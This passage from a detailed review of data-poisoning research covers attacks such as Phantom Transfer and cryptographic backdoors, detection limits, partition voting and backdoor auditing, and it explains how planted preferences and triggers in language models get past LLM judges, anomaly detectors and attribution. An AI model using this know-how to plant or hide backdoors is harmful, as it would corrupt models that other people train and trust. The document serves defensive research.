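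An average of 36% is still far above the 0.25% after clean training, so a developer could not rely on paraphrasing alone. Paraphrasing may have had less effect because the answers were short, and an answer that is just a number or a name leaves almost nothing to reword. It might remove more from longer answers, but those would also leave more room for the teacher's preference to show.

Training on the poisoned data also lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which a developer might notice. The model scored 23% to 36% after training on Gemma's poisoned answers, compared with 56% after training on Gemma's clean ones. A developer without a clean version for comparison might attribute the low score to the short answers.

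### Detectors that had more help

Draganov and colleagues also filtered the data with several methods that search internal representations for unusual examples, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. This is weak evidence against those methods, because they look for a group of examples unlike the rest, and every example in the main datasets was poisoned.

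In a more informative test, the team trained a small version of Gemma as a classifier, using 12,000 clean examples and 12,000 poisoned ones for each target, all correctly labelled. It labelled 40% of new examples correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. The poison therefore leaves traces that a program can learn to recognise, but they are too faint to identify most single examples.

The team then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on only the poisoned examples that the classifier had mistaken for clean. The attack's success rate was 0% for Stalin, the target that the classifier recognised best. The other three attacks still worked, with success rates of 34% for Catholicism, 36% for the UK and 56% for Reagan.

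This defence stopped one attack in four, but it relied on thousands of labelled examples of the attack, which a real developer couldn't collect without knowing about it. But a developer who suspected a particular target could generate poisoned examples for it with the published method and train a classifier on them. It is not known whether that would work against an attacker who used a different teacher.

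### How much of the data has to be poisoned

An attacker who wants to use Phantom Transfer needs to control a large share of the dataset. The team tested how much by training Gemma on mixes of poisoned answers about Catholicism and clean ones. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

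This is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, where a few hundred documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean data. A commenter on the team's post offered a plausible explanation. Clean examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they never teach the model to ignore it. But when an opinion is meant to appear everywhere, every clean example can pull the model back towards its normal behaviour.

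The finding means developers can defend a model without reading the training data, by adding enough clean data, though Draganov and colleagues point out that this much data has to come from a source the developer trusts. The finding also narrows the range of plausible attackers. One volunteer among thousands could not supply 40% of a fine-tuning set, but a contractor who delivers the whole set could, as could the maker of a model that other companies use to write their training examples. Splitting the writing between two such models would not help if both were compromised. When a poisoned Gemma and a poisoned GPT-4.1 each wrote half the answers, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 22% to 44% of the time.

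The type of prompt also matters. Gemma named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of poisoned answers to narrower prompts, including factual questions. If people can check only part of a dataset, the open-ended prompts are therefore a sensible place to start.

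Adding the narrow prompts to poisoned open-ended examples, however, produced a stronger effect than adding clean examples. Draganov and colleagues take this as evidence that even short factual answers carry some poison. Another commenter suggested that they may carry none, and that the clean examples weaken the effect more than the narrow ones do.

The team also built a backdoor from data that was half clean. The trained models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing did much to prevent it. The reverse backdoor, meant to make mentions of Catholicism trigger admiration for Reagan, worked much less well.

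### What carries the poison

The researchers don't know which features of the answers transmit the preference. Models from different companies may learn similar associations between styles of wording and subjects because they all train on human language. A model that favors the UK might phrase even an unrelated answer in a way that other models associate with the UK. This would explain why the attack works across model families and why open-ended answers, which allow more choice of wording, are the most effective.

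In another experiment, the team directly changed a teacher's internal activations to make it express admiration, and left the obvious references in the data. A judge could easily have flagged these answers, some of which brought God into a question about zoos. But students trained on this data named the target or something closely related at most 26% of the time, and usually less than 20%. A judge can therefore mostly assess how openly a dataset praises something, which is a poor guide to how strongly the data will affect a model.

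People might notice patterns that the judges missed. The researchers thought their poisoned samples looked harmless but did not formally test this with human reviewers. They also tested the attack only on short answers and supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether it would work on longer conversations or in reinforcement learning.

### A small dose among ordinary contributions

Furukawa and Oprea's experiments are closer to the usual problem of finding a little poison in a mostly clean dataset. They studied companies that fine-tune models on examples contributed by the public. Their attacker wants to recover other people's contributed questions, which may contain private or valuable information. The attacker adds examples in which a user asks for a question on some topic and the model responds with one. After training, the model is more likely to recite other contributors'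 questions when asked for a question.

The method needs very little poison. With 50 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones, the attacker could recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word from one 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.4%. Changing the amount of benign data made little difference, so a developer could not dilute this poison as easily as Phantom Transfer's.

To test whether filtering would help, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with the 5,040 benign ones and tried a judge and three anomaly detectors designed for text. They report the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with the true positive rate:

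F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate)

A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1. The best result was 0.378, which CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text in a dataset looks like, achieved when it examined only the responses. It caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of its flags were correct. That implies a false positive rate of about 1.3%, so it had found a real difference between poisoned and clean responses. The attack relies on responses that are themselves questions, which probably look unusual among solutions to mathematics problems. When CVDD examined only the instructions, it found no poison.

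The judge scored 0.024. It caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and its precision of 1.7% implies that it flagged about 4.7% of the benign ones, so it did no better than chance. It checked for quality, safety and privacy problems, and a well-written mathematics question has none of these.

Furukawa and Oprea did not train a model on the filtered data. Their other results suggest that even the best filter was too weak, because it would have left about 61 poisoned examples, and 50 were enough in the earlier test. They also did not try a judge that had been told about the attack, which might have done far better. Phantom Transfer survived an informed judge, but a request for a question is easy to recognise once someone knows to look for it. A two-stage judge might not need to be told, because a random sample of 1,000 examples from this dataset would include about 20 poisoned ones.

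## What detection can and cannot achieve in principle

The judges and detectors in the earlier sections failed for reasons specific to their designs, so better ones might have succeeded. Other limits apply to every design, and these depend on how much poisoned samples differ from clean ones and on what the developer knows about both.

### A limit on filters that judge one sample at a time

Suppose clean samples follow a probability distribution P and poisoned samples follow a distribution Q. The total variation distance between the two is

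TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum covers every possible sample x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no sample could come from both. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of samples.

A filter that judges each sample by itself defines such a set, namely the samples it would remove. Its true positive rate is the probability of that set under Q, and its false positive rate is the probability under P. Therefore:

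true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, state an equivalent limit in terms of a detector's error rate. This limit holds even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly.

Suppose poisoned fine-tuning answers differ from clean ones only in their spelling. British spelling appears in 15% of the poisoned answers and 10% of the clean ones, so the total variation distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. The best filter removes every answer with British spelling. It catches 15% of the poisoned answers and loses 10% of the clean ones, a gap of five percentage points, which equals the distance.

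For a different kind of poison at the same distance, a filter with a 1% false positive rate could have a true positive rate of at most 6%. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, it would remove about 98 clean examples and at most 15 poisoned ones. To catch 90% of the poison, a filter would have to remove at least 85% of the clean data.

Nobody can calculate this distance for real text, because the distributions of web pages and of an attacker's future samples are unknown. Experiments can only give a lower bound. If a filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the distance for that poison is at least 0.8. When a filter fails, as the judges did on Phantom Transfer by catching less than 6% of the poison, the distance could still be large, because a better filter might exist.

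The distance also depends on the information available to the filter. A filter that measures only a document's length is limited by the distance between the two distributions of lengths, which may be much smaller than the distance for the full text. Extra information, such as who supplied the document, can increase the distance but never reduce it. Provenance records can therefore improve detection even when the text looks ordinary.

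### Testing many samples together

Small differences add up over many samples. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 answers, 40% of them poisoned in the way just described. If all the answers were clean, about 1,000 would have British spelling, with a standard deviation of 30. The poisoned delivery has about 1,200, with 600 from the 6,000 clean answers and 600 from the 4,000 poisoned ones. A developer who knows the usual rate can be almost certain this delivery is different.

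The developer still doesn't know which answers to remove. Half of the 1,200 answers with British spelling are clean, and 3,400 poisoned answers have American spelling. Removing all 1,200 would only reduce the poisoned share from 40% to 38.6%. It makes more sense to reject the whole delivery or question the supplier, who may simply have hired British writers.

This test can also miss a small dose. If 250 of the 10,000 answers are poisoned, the expected count rises from 1,000 to 1,012.5, well within ordinary variation. Even the best test based on the count would be wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

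Pichler and colleagues give a general limit on detection. For N independent samples, of which a fraction γ is poisoned on average, the total variation distance between a clean dataset and a poisoned one is at most γN × TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) is the distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned samples. An error rate of 10% requires this product to be at least 0.8. If TV(P, Q) is 0.05, the dataset must contain at least 16 poisoned samples on average. Reaching this minimum does not guarantee detection, and in the spelling example 250 poisoned samples were still too few.

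The same limit means that an attack that works can't be completely undetectable. Training turns a dataset into a model, so poisoning can't change the probability of any outcome by more than the distance between the clean and poisoned datasets. If poisoned data always produces a backdoor and clean data never does, the datasets must be at distance 1. With 250 poisoned samples, the distance per sample must then be at least 1/250, or 0.004. This minimum barely helps a developer who filters samples one at a time, because at that distance a filter's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

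According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), an attacker who can alter TV × N samples on average can make a dataset drawn from one distribution look exactly like a dataset drawn from the other. If all 10,000 answers in the spelling example were poisoned, the supplier could change about 500 of them from British to American spelling, and no test would find a difference. The poison would also stop working, because the data would be the same as clean data. A real attacker would try to remove only the differences that the developer tests for and keep those that affect the model.

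### Detecting an unknown attack

To build the best filter in the spelling example, the developer needs to know how the poison differs from clean data. Pichler and colleagues studied the case where the developer has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean samples, but knows nothing about the attack.

If the number of possible samples is infinite, no detector can work against every attack. For any detector, there is provably some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing, even if poisoned and clean samples hardly overlap.

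A simplified case shows why. Suppose clean samples are spread evenly over an enormous number of possible images, and the attacker draws every poisoned sample from a secret list of one in every thousand of those images. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.999. Someone with the list could catch every poisoned sample and wrongly remove only 0.1% of the clean ones. To anyone else, each poisoned image looks ordinary, and only repeated images could reveal that the list exists.

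If the number of possible samples is finite, samples eventually repeat and detection becomes possible. Pichler and colleagues calculated how much training data a universal detector would need for an error rate of 10%. The minimum is about ten samples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and 10^3697 samples for images the size of those in CIFAR-10.

The theorem covers every conceivable kind of clean data, including artificial cases like this one, and does not require the poison to have any effect on the model. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't rule out detectors that work on real data against particular attacks. They conclude that every working detector relies on assumptions about the data or the attack, whether or not its designers state them. They also prove that if a program can learn from clean data to recognise unfamiliar data, a detector with enough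 clean samples can do almost as well as one that knows the poison's distribution.

They also built an attack on a simple detector whose assumption the attacker knows. The detector combines each data point's coordinates and label into one number, then checks whether these numbers are distributed as they would be in clean data. The attacker flips the labels of some points and moves those points so that the distribution of the numbers stays the same. With about half of 150 points poisoned, the trained classifier's decisions changed, but the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to suggest poisoning.

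### Triggers that are ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion with photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to mistake other things with hats for cats. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and the labels were correct, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them.

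An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ordinary ImageNet data classify the picture as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other classes made a model more likely to classify them as deer. A detector that searches for features with a strong effect on predictions would find the ball and the antlers along with any planted trigger.

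These examples illustrate the claim but don't prove it, and the pasted hats were only somewhat realistic. A developer who knew how often cats wear hats in clean data could notice that there were too many. This is consistent with the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues, who argue only that detection is impossible without knowledge of what clean data looks like.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, found that many everyday objects can serve as triggers. They searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. They then took unedited photographs of these combinations, such as jeans with a guitar or a motorcycle, and changed the labels to a class of their choice. The relabelled images made up 20% of the training data. On Open Images, the resulting models gave the chosen label to 68% of pictures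 with the trigger. They classified 72% of other pictures correctly, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor.

Activation clustering found only about 10% of this poison. Spectral signatures found 65%, but removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. One likely reason is that about a third of the poison remained, which is still a large amount.

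The study shows that a trigger can be an object nobody would find suspicious. It is weaker evidence that poisoned samples are impossible to recognise, because the samples in the study had wrong labels, and a reviewer who compared each picture with its label could have caught them.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions they make:

| The defence assumes that | An attacker can |
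|---|---|
| poisoned samples form a separate group in the model's representations | weaken the tie between trigger and label, as Qi and colleagues did |
| the trigger is small or has a particular shape | use an object such as a hat |
| poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones | keep the labels correct |

Certified voting schemes, covered in the next section, assume that a model can classify well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison.

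### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g(k) be the average output, on examples with the feature, of models whose training data included k other examples with it. The output is the model's score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more example:

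s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one extra photograph makes the model much better at recognising the breed, while grass is a weak feature.

The resulting detector has four steps:

1. Train many models on random halves of the dataset. The team trained 100,000 for each experiment.
2. For every pair of examples, estimate how much including one in the training data raises the model's output on the other.
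3. Search for groups of examples that raise each other's outputs much more than the rest of the dataset does.
4. Remove the examples that appear most often in these groups, then train the final model on the rest.

If the backdoor is stronger than every other feature by a wide enough margin, and the estimates in step 2 are accurate enough, the best group of the right size is provably the set of poisoned examples. But finding that group exactly would take far too long, and the developer doesn't know its size. The team therefore tried several sizes and used an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

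They tested the detector on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates of 1.5% to 10%. Without a defence, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with the trigger. After filtering, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A 2021 method by Jin, Sun and Rinard did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71% on another.

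The team knew which examples were poisoned, so they could also check the assumption itself. They paired poisoned examples with clean ones and compared their estimated backdoor strength. In seven of the eight set-ups, the poisoned example scored higher in at least 97% of pairs. In the eighth, the figure was 61%, where guessing would give 50%. The models in that set-up were trained on random halves of the dataset, which already contained so much poison that adding more hardly changed the model, so the strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked. When the team trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the figure rose to 99%.

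This failure shows a gap in the argument for the assumption. For a backdoor to work, its strength must be high at some number of poisoned examples, but the developer's random subsets may contain a different number. An adaptive attacker could add extra poison to exploit this. The developer could try several subset sizes, but each would need its own collection of models.

An attacker could also divide the poison among several weaker triggers, or target a dataset that already contains a stronger natural feature. The detector might then remove clean examples first. None of the eight attacks was designed to evade the detector, so it is unclear how much effectiveness an attacker would lose by evading it.

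Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defence has no basis for singling out a backdoor if a natural feature would make a better trigger. A developer might still want to single out the backdoor, because whoever planted it probably intends to use it, but a detector that examines only the data can't determine intent.

### A proof that effective attacks are detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They define an effective attack and prove that it must leave a detectable difference between a dataset known to be clean and one that may be poisoned.

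Their test measures how well each possible label for an input fits each dataset. A label's p-value is, roughly, the share of examples in the dataset that fit at least as badly as the input would with that label. The prediction set at threshold ε contains every label whose p-value is above ε.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify military jets as airliners when they have a small coloured square. For a picture of such a jet, the p-values might be:

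| Label | Clean data | Possibly poisoned data | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military jet | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Airliner | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the prediction set from the clean data contains only "military jet" and the set from the other dataset contains only "airliner". The test flags the picture because the two sets have no label in common. To check for a common label, the test takes the smaller of each label's two p-values and compares the largest of these with the threshold. Here the largest is 0.03, which is below the threshold.

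An attack counts as effective on an input at level r if it meets two conditions:

- With the clean data, the attacker's label has a p-value below r and below that of the true label.
- With the poisoned data, the attacker's label has a p-value above r and no other label does.

These conditions guarantee that the prediction sets at threshold r have no label in common, so detection follows almost directly from the definition. The rest of the proof shows that such disjoint sets would be unusual without an attack. It assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Each prediction set then omits the true label with probability at most ε. If the two datasets are also independent, the sets have no common label with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% for ε = 0.05.

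The two calculations are probably not independent, because they use the same test input and, in the experiments, much of the same training data. Even without independence, the limit rises only to 2ε, or 10%.

That limit applies when both datasets are clean. For poisoned datasets, the team measured the false positive rate by experiment. With 1% poison and a threshold of 0.05, the test flagged 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger and 1.6% of clean ones. For German traffic signs, it flagged 98.3% of images with the trigger and none of the clean ones. With the smallest amount of poison, the attack on traffic signs succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and the test missed 99.7% of the signs with the trigger. These misses are consistent with the guarantee, which covers only effective attacks.

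This result is compatible with that of Khaddaj and colleagues because the two assume different information. Khaddaj and colleagues consider a developer who has one untrusted dataset and no other information. Esfandiari and colleagues assume that the developer also has a clean dataset and can therefore test for changes. The test can flag a hat trigger if the clean data doesn't connect hats with cats, but not the tennis ball, which has the same effect on models trained on either dataset. It might also flag a legitimate update that added many genuine photographs of cats in hats.

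The test also identifies suspicious inputs, not the training samples responsible, and it shows an effect only if the developer has an input that contains the trigger. It is better suited to checking updates to a trusted dataset, or inputs to a model in use, than to cleaning a web crawl that has no trusted earlier version.

Other guarantees also depend on conditions that an attacker can influence. *RPP* (2026) describes a detector that is guaranteed to find a poisoned sample only if the trigger is large enough. Pichler and colleagues point out that defences that use random noise to obscure triggers have guarantees only against very small triggers.

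### Backdoors planted by whoever runs the training

The attackers discussed so far could only supply or alter data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a stronger attacker, such as a company that trains a model for a customer. They show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, this attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can detect in practice.

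An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a digital signature check to a model. The backdoor activates only when an input contains a valid signature, and producing one requires the attacker's private key. A customer who can query the model but can't inspect its workings has no practical way to find such an input.

Another method works on certain simple models that learn from randomly chosen features. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a customer who has the model's weights and all the training data can't detect the backdoor.

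Data filters cannot detect the second method because it uses no poisoned samples. A verifiable record of the training run would be more relevant, as long as it also showed where the random numbers came from.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) showed that an attacker who affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. Such an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on the labelled examples teaches the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

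Kaneko tested two secret rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 numbers. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was in the upper half of the possible range. The hard rule depended on the sum of all 16 numbers after each was multiplied by a secret weight.

Under the easy rule, backdoored models with 10,000 triggers in their training data distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders with the same amount of labelled data reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, neither the models nor the defenders did noticeably better than guessing.

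Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not finding poisoned samples. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which may be available only after testers discover the backdoor or somebody uses it. As another way to get examples, Kaneko used a program that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. When a backdoor required several strings to appear together, the program provided good enough examples for up to eight strings but usually failed with ten.

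The proof doesn't cover attackers who use their secret to optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way.

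## Defences that do not depend on spotting each poisoned sample

Some poison will get past any filter, so developers also need ways to limit its effect. They can restrict how much each source contributes or train in a way that stops a few bad samples from changing the result. After training, they can test the model for backdoors and trace any failure back to the data.

### Giving open sources less influence

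Graf and colleagues propose, but did not test, three changes to pretraining pipelines that would make it harder to poison a model through web comments.

One defence is to handle comments separately when extracting text from a page. The developer could delete them all or filter them separately, for example by quality or age. Few pages have comments, so deleting them would leave most of the crawl unchanged. The extraction tool would need to recognise only a few formats, because WordPress ran 85% of the comment sections. But user-written text can be valuable, like the Reddit explanations that DCLM's classifier learned from. A separate filter would keep more of this text and would score the comment itself instead of the page around it, though it could still miss a fluent false claim.

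Developers could also flag or down-weight pages that let anyone post without an account. If a developer kept only one in ten of these pages, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to sample about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. The honest text on those pages would also lose influence, and the attacker could move to sites that require an account.

A cap on each website's contribution would do little against this attack, because the comments could be on thousands of different sites. It would work better against someone who owns a few sites, such as a buyer of expired domains. Caps also suit fine-tuning data. If no contributor may supply more than 1% of the examples, an attacker who wants the 40% share that worked for Phantom Transfer needs 40 accounts. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer can detect fake accounts.

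The third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and treat the page as riskier if new user-written text appears between crawls. Honest people post comments all the time, so this would probably flag many harmless pages. A developer could instead use a comment only if it is still there in a later snapshot, which would give moderators time to remove malicious ones. That would not stop an attacker who posts early on a site that nobody moderates.

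### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It has three steps:

1. Use a hash function to assign each training sample to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

Each poisoned sample is in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote, however powerful it is.

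Suppose 1,000 models classify a picture. Of these, 600 vote for "stop sign", 300 for "speed limit" and 100 for other labels. An attacker who corrupts one of the 600 models can make it vote for "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 150 corrupted models the vote is tied at 450 each, and one more changes the answer. The vote therefore tolerates 150 poisoned parts if ties go to "stop sign" and 149 if they go to "speed limit". In general:

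tolerated samples = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Each sample the attacker adds or removes counts as one change toward this number. Altering an existing sample counts as two, because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different part. Each input has its own guarantee. If another picture splits the models 510 to 490, its label tolerates at most ten changes.

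The guarantee applies even if the developer's dataset is already poisoned. If it contains at most 149 planted samples, deleting them all would make at most 149 changes, too few to alter the answer in the example. The models therefore give the same answer they would have given without the poison, although that answer could still be wrong.

Knowing the defence does not help the attacker either, because the calculation already assumes that every poisoned sample falls into a different part and completely controls that part's model. For this to hold, the developer must assign each sample to a part based only on the sample itself, so that adding one sample cannot reshuffle the others. Training must also be repeatable, which Levine and Feizi ensured by sorting the samples and fixing the random seeds.

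The guarantee reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a small share of the data. The last column of the table shows how many samples could be added or removed with half of the test images still certain to get the correct label.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
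| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

With k models, the guarantee covers at most k/2 changes, so a large guarantee needs many models. Adding models helped on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, but made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse on photographs.

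Nine changes amount to 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Qi and colleagues' attacks on the same dataset used 150 mislabelled images, far more than the guarantee covers for a typical picture, though the vote might still resist such an attack.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

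Training all the models takes fairly little compute, because each uses only its own part of the data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about a minute and a half each on one graphics processor. Using the models takes more compute, because the developer has to run every one of them to answer each question.

The loss of accuracy may be hard to avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as little data as possible. The main way to improve the defence would then be to find models that need fewer examples.

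### Voting with language models

Partition voting looks impractical for pretraining. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models, all of which would have to agree. If a developer split Apertus's 15 trillion tokens into 500 parts, each part would have 30 billion tokens, which suits a model with 1.5 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have to run 500 of these models in place of one with 70 billion parameters.

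*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapted the method to fine-tuning and preference training. The models vote on each token in turn. Changing one token can change every token after it, a problem that image classifiers don't have. A guarantee that no word will change is also stricter than most users need, because many differently worded answers are equally good.

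Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. An answer is stable if a given number of poisoned samples cannot change any of its tokens. It is valid if that many poisoned samples cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

An unstable answer can still be hard to turn into something dangerous. Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of an answer, with 40 votes for "You", 38 for "To", and the rest scattered. Two poisoned samples could make "To" win, but the change might not matter. To make a harmful word with no votes win, the attacker has to take votes from both leaders until it has more than either. Taking 27 of their 78 votes leaves them with 26 and 25, so the attacker needs about 27 poisoned samples.

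The team certified that an attacker who changed up to 0.5% of the training data could not make an agent produce certain harmful tool calls. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The guarantees were stronger after supervised fine-tuning than after direct preference optimisation. Running all the models is slow, and fine-tuning only part of each model makes it faster but weakens the guarantee. The method also doesn't protect against poison in the pretraining data if all the voting models start from the same base model, since each would inherit the backdoor.

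Developers also have to decide what counts as the same vote. If the models write whole answers, 95 clean models might word the same answer in 95 ways, while five poisoned models repeat one sentence and win. *SMSR* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents whose memories, the notes they keep between tasks, have been poisoned. In a small test where the system counted identical answers, the attack succeeded 93% of the time. In a larger test where it counted each answer's verdict instead, the attack succeeded 38% of the time.

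### Testing the finished model

A company that buys or downloads a model often has no access to its training data, so it can only examine the model. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, studied this problem for several years in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), covers image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. Finding poisoned training data was outside TrojAI's scope.

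The research teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

Both approaches produce false alarms, partly because clean models have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. If most cows in the training images are on grass, for example, a model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were developed on, and a method built for images usually needed substantial work before it could handle text.

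Most tests used backdoors that nearly always worked. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from models whose backdoors succeeded more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing, but 12 models are too few to settle whether less reliable backdoors are generally harder to detect. In an earlier round on question answering, most detectors did almost as well on the less reliable backdoors.

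An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly. If it works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 96% chance of working at least once in 30 attempts.

The programme also tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on a direction in a model's activations. The probes usually detected when a backdoor was active, and the signal typically appeared by the model's fourth layer. But the researchers trained each probe on examples containing the trigger, so a defender would normally have to find the trigger first.

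TrojAI found no method guaranteed to remove a backdoor completely, and the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. Its report calls detection in large language models an unsolved problem and recommends that organisations combine careful data sourcing, records of where models came from, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

Auditors can also test a language model by asking it questions. Draganov and colleagues asked models they had poisoned with Phantom Transfer about their favourite things, and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers were suspicious. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of the plain attack, which made a model favour Ronald Reagan, but it also flagged 30% of the evaluations of an unpoisoned model.

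That false positive rate would be a serious problem for anyone screening many models. If ten of 1,000 models were poisoned this way, one round of questions would flag all ten and about 297 clean ones.

Other audits did less well. Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another, barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. Writing the first few words of a model's answer and seeing how it continued gave mixed results. That method and direct questioning did much worse on the backdoored version of the attack, which makes a model favour Catholicism when a question mentions Reagan. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably see mostly normal behaviour.

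### Tracing a failure back to the training data

When someone finds a backdoor, the developer needs to know which data caused it. Tracing the data is easiest if the trigger is known and the developer has kept the training data. A text search would find all 250 documents in an attack like that of Souly and colleagues, because each contains the trigger. The same search would not work for the plain version of Phantom Transfer, which has no trigger, or for poisoned samples that never show the behaviour they train into the model.

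Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Khaddaj and colleagues did this by comparing thousands of models trained on different subsets of the data, which is infeasible for a large language model. Influence functions do not require this retraining, but it is unclear whether they are accurate enough to pick out a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

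Extra poisoned documents make attribution harder. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents and the attacker has planted 600. Deleting any one of them leaves the backdoor working, so each appears harmless when tested this way. The developer would have to delete at least 351 to disable the backdoor.

With provenance records, the developer can search for the poison by testing whole sources at once. If one of 64 contractors supplied it, the developer can retrain without half of them and see whether the backdoor disappears. Repeating this on whichever half contains the poisoner identifies the contractor in six rounds. That is feasible for a small fine-tuning job, but for pretraining, each round would mean training the whole model again. The search can also fail if two contractors each supplied enough poison, because the backdoor survives whenever either one's data remains.

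### Poison at more than one stage

Poison in one dataset sometimes has little effect until it combines with poison in another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, the preference data or both.

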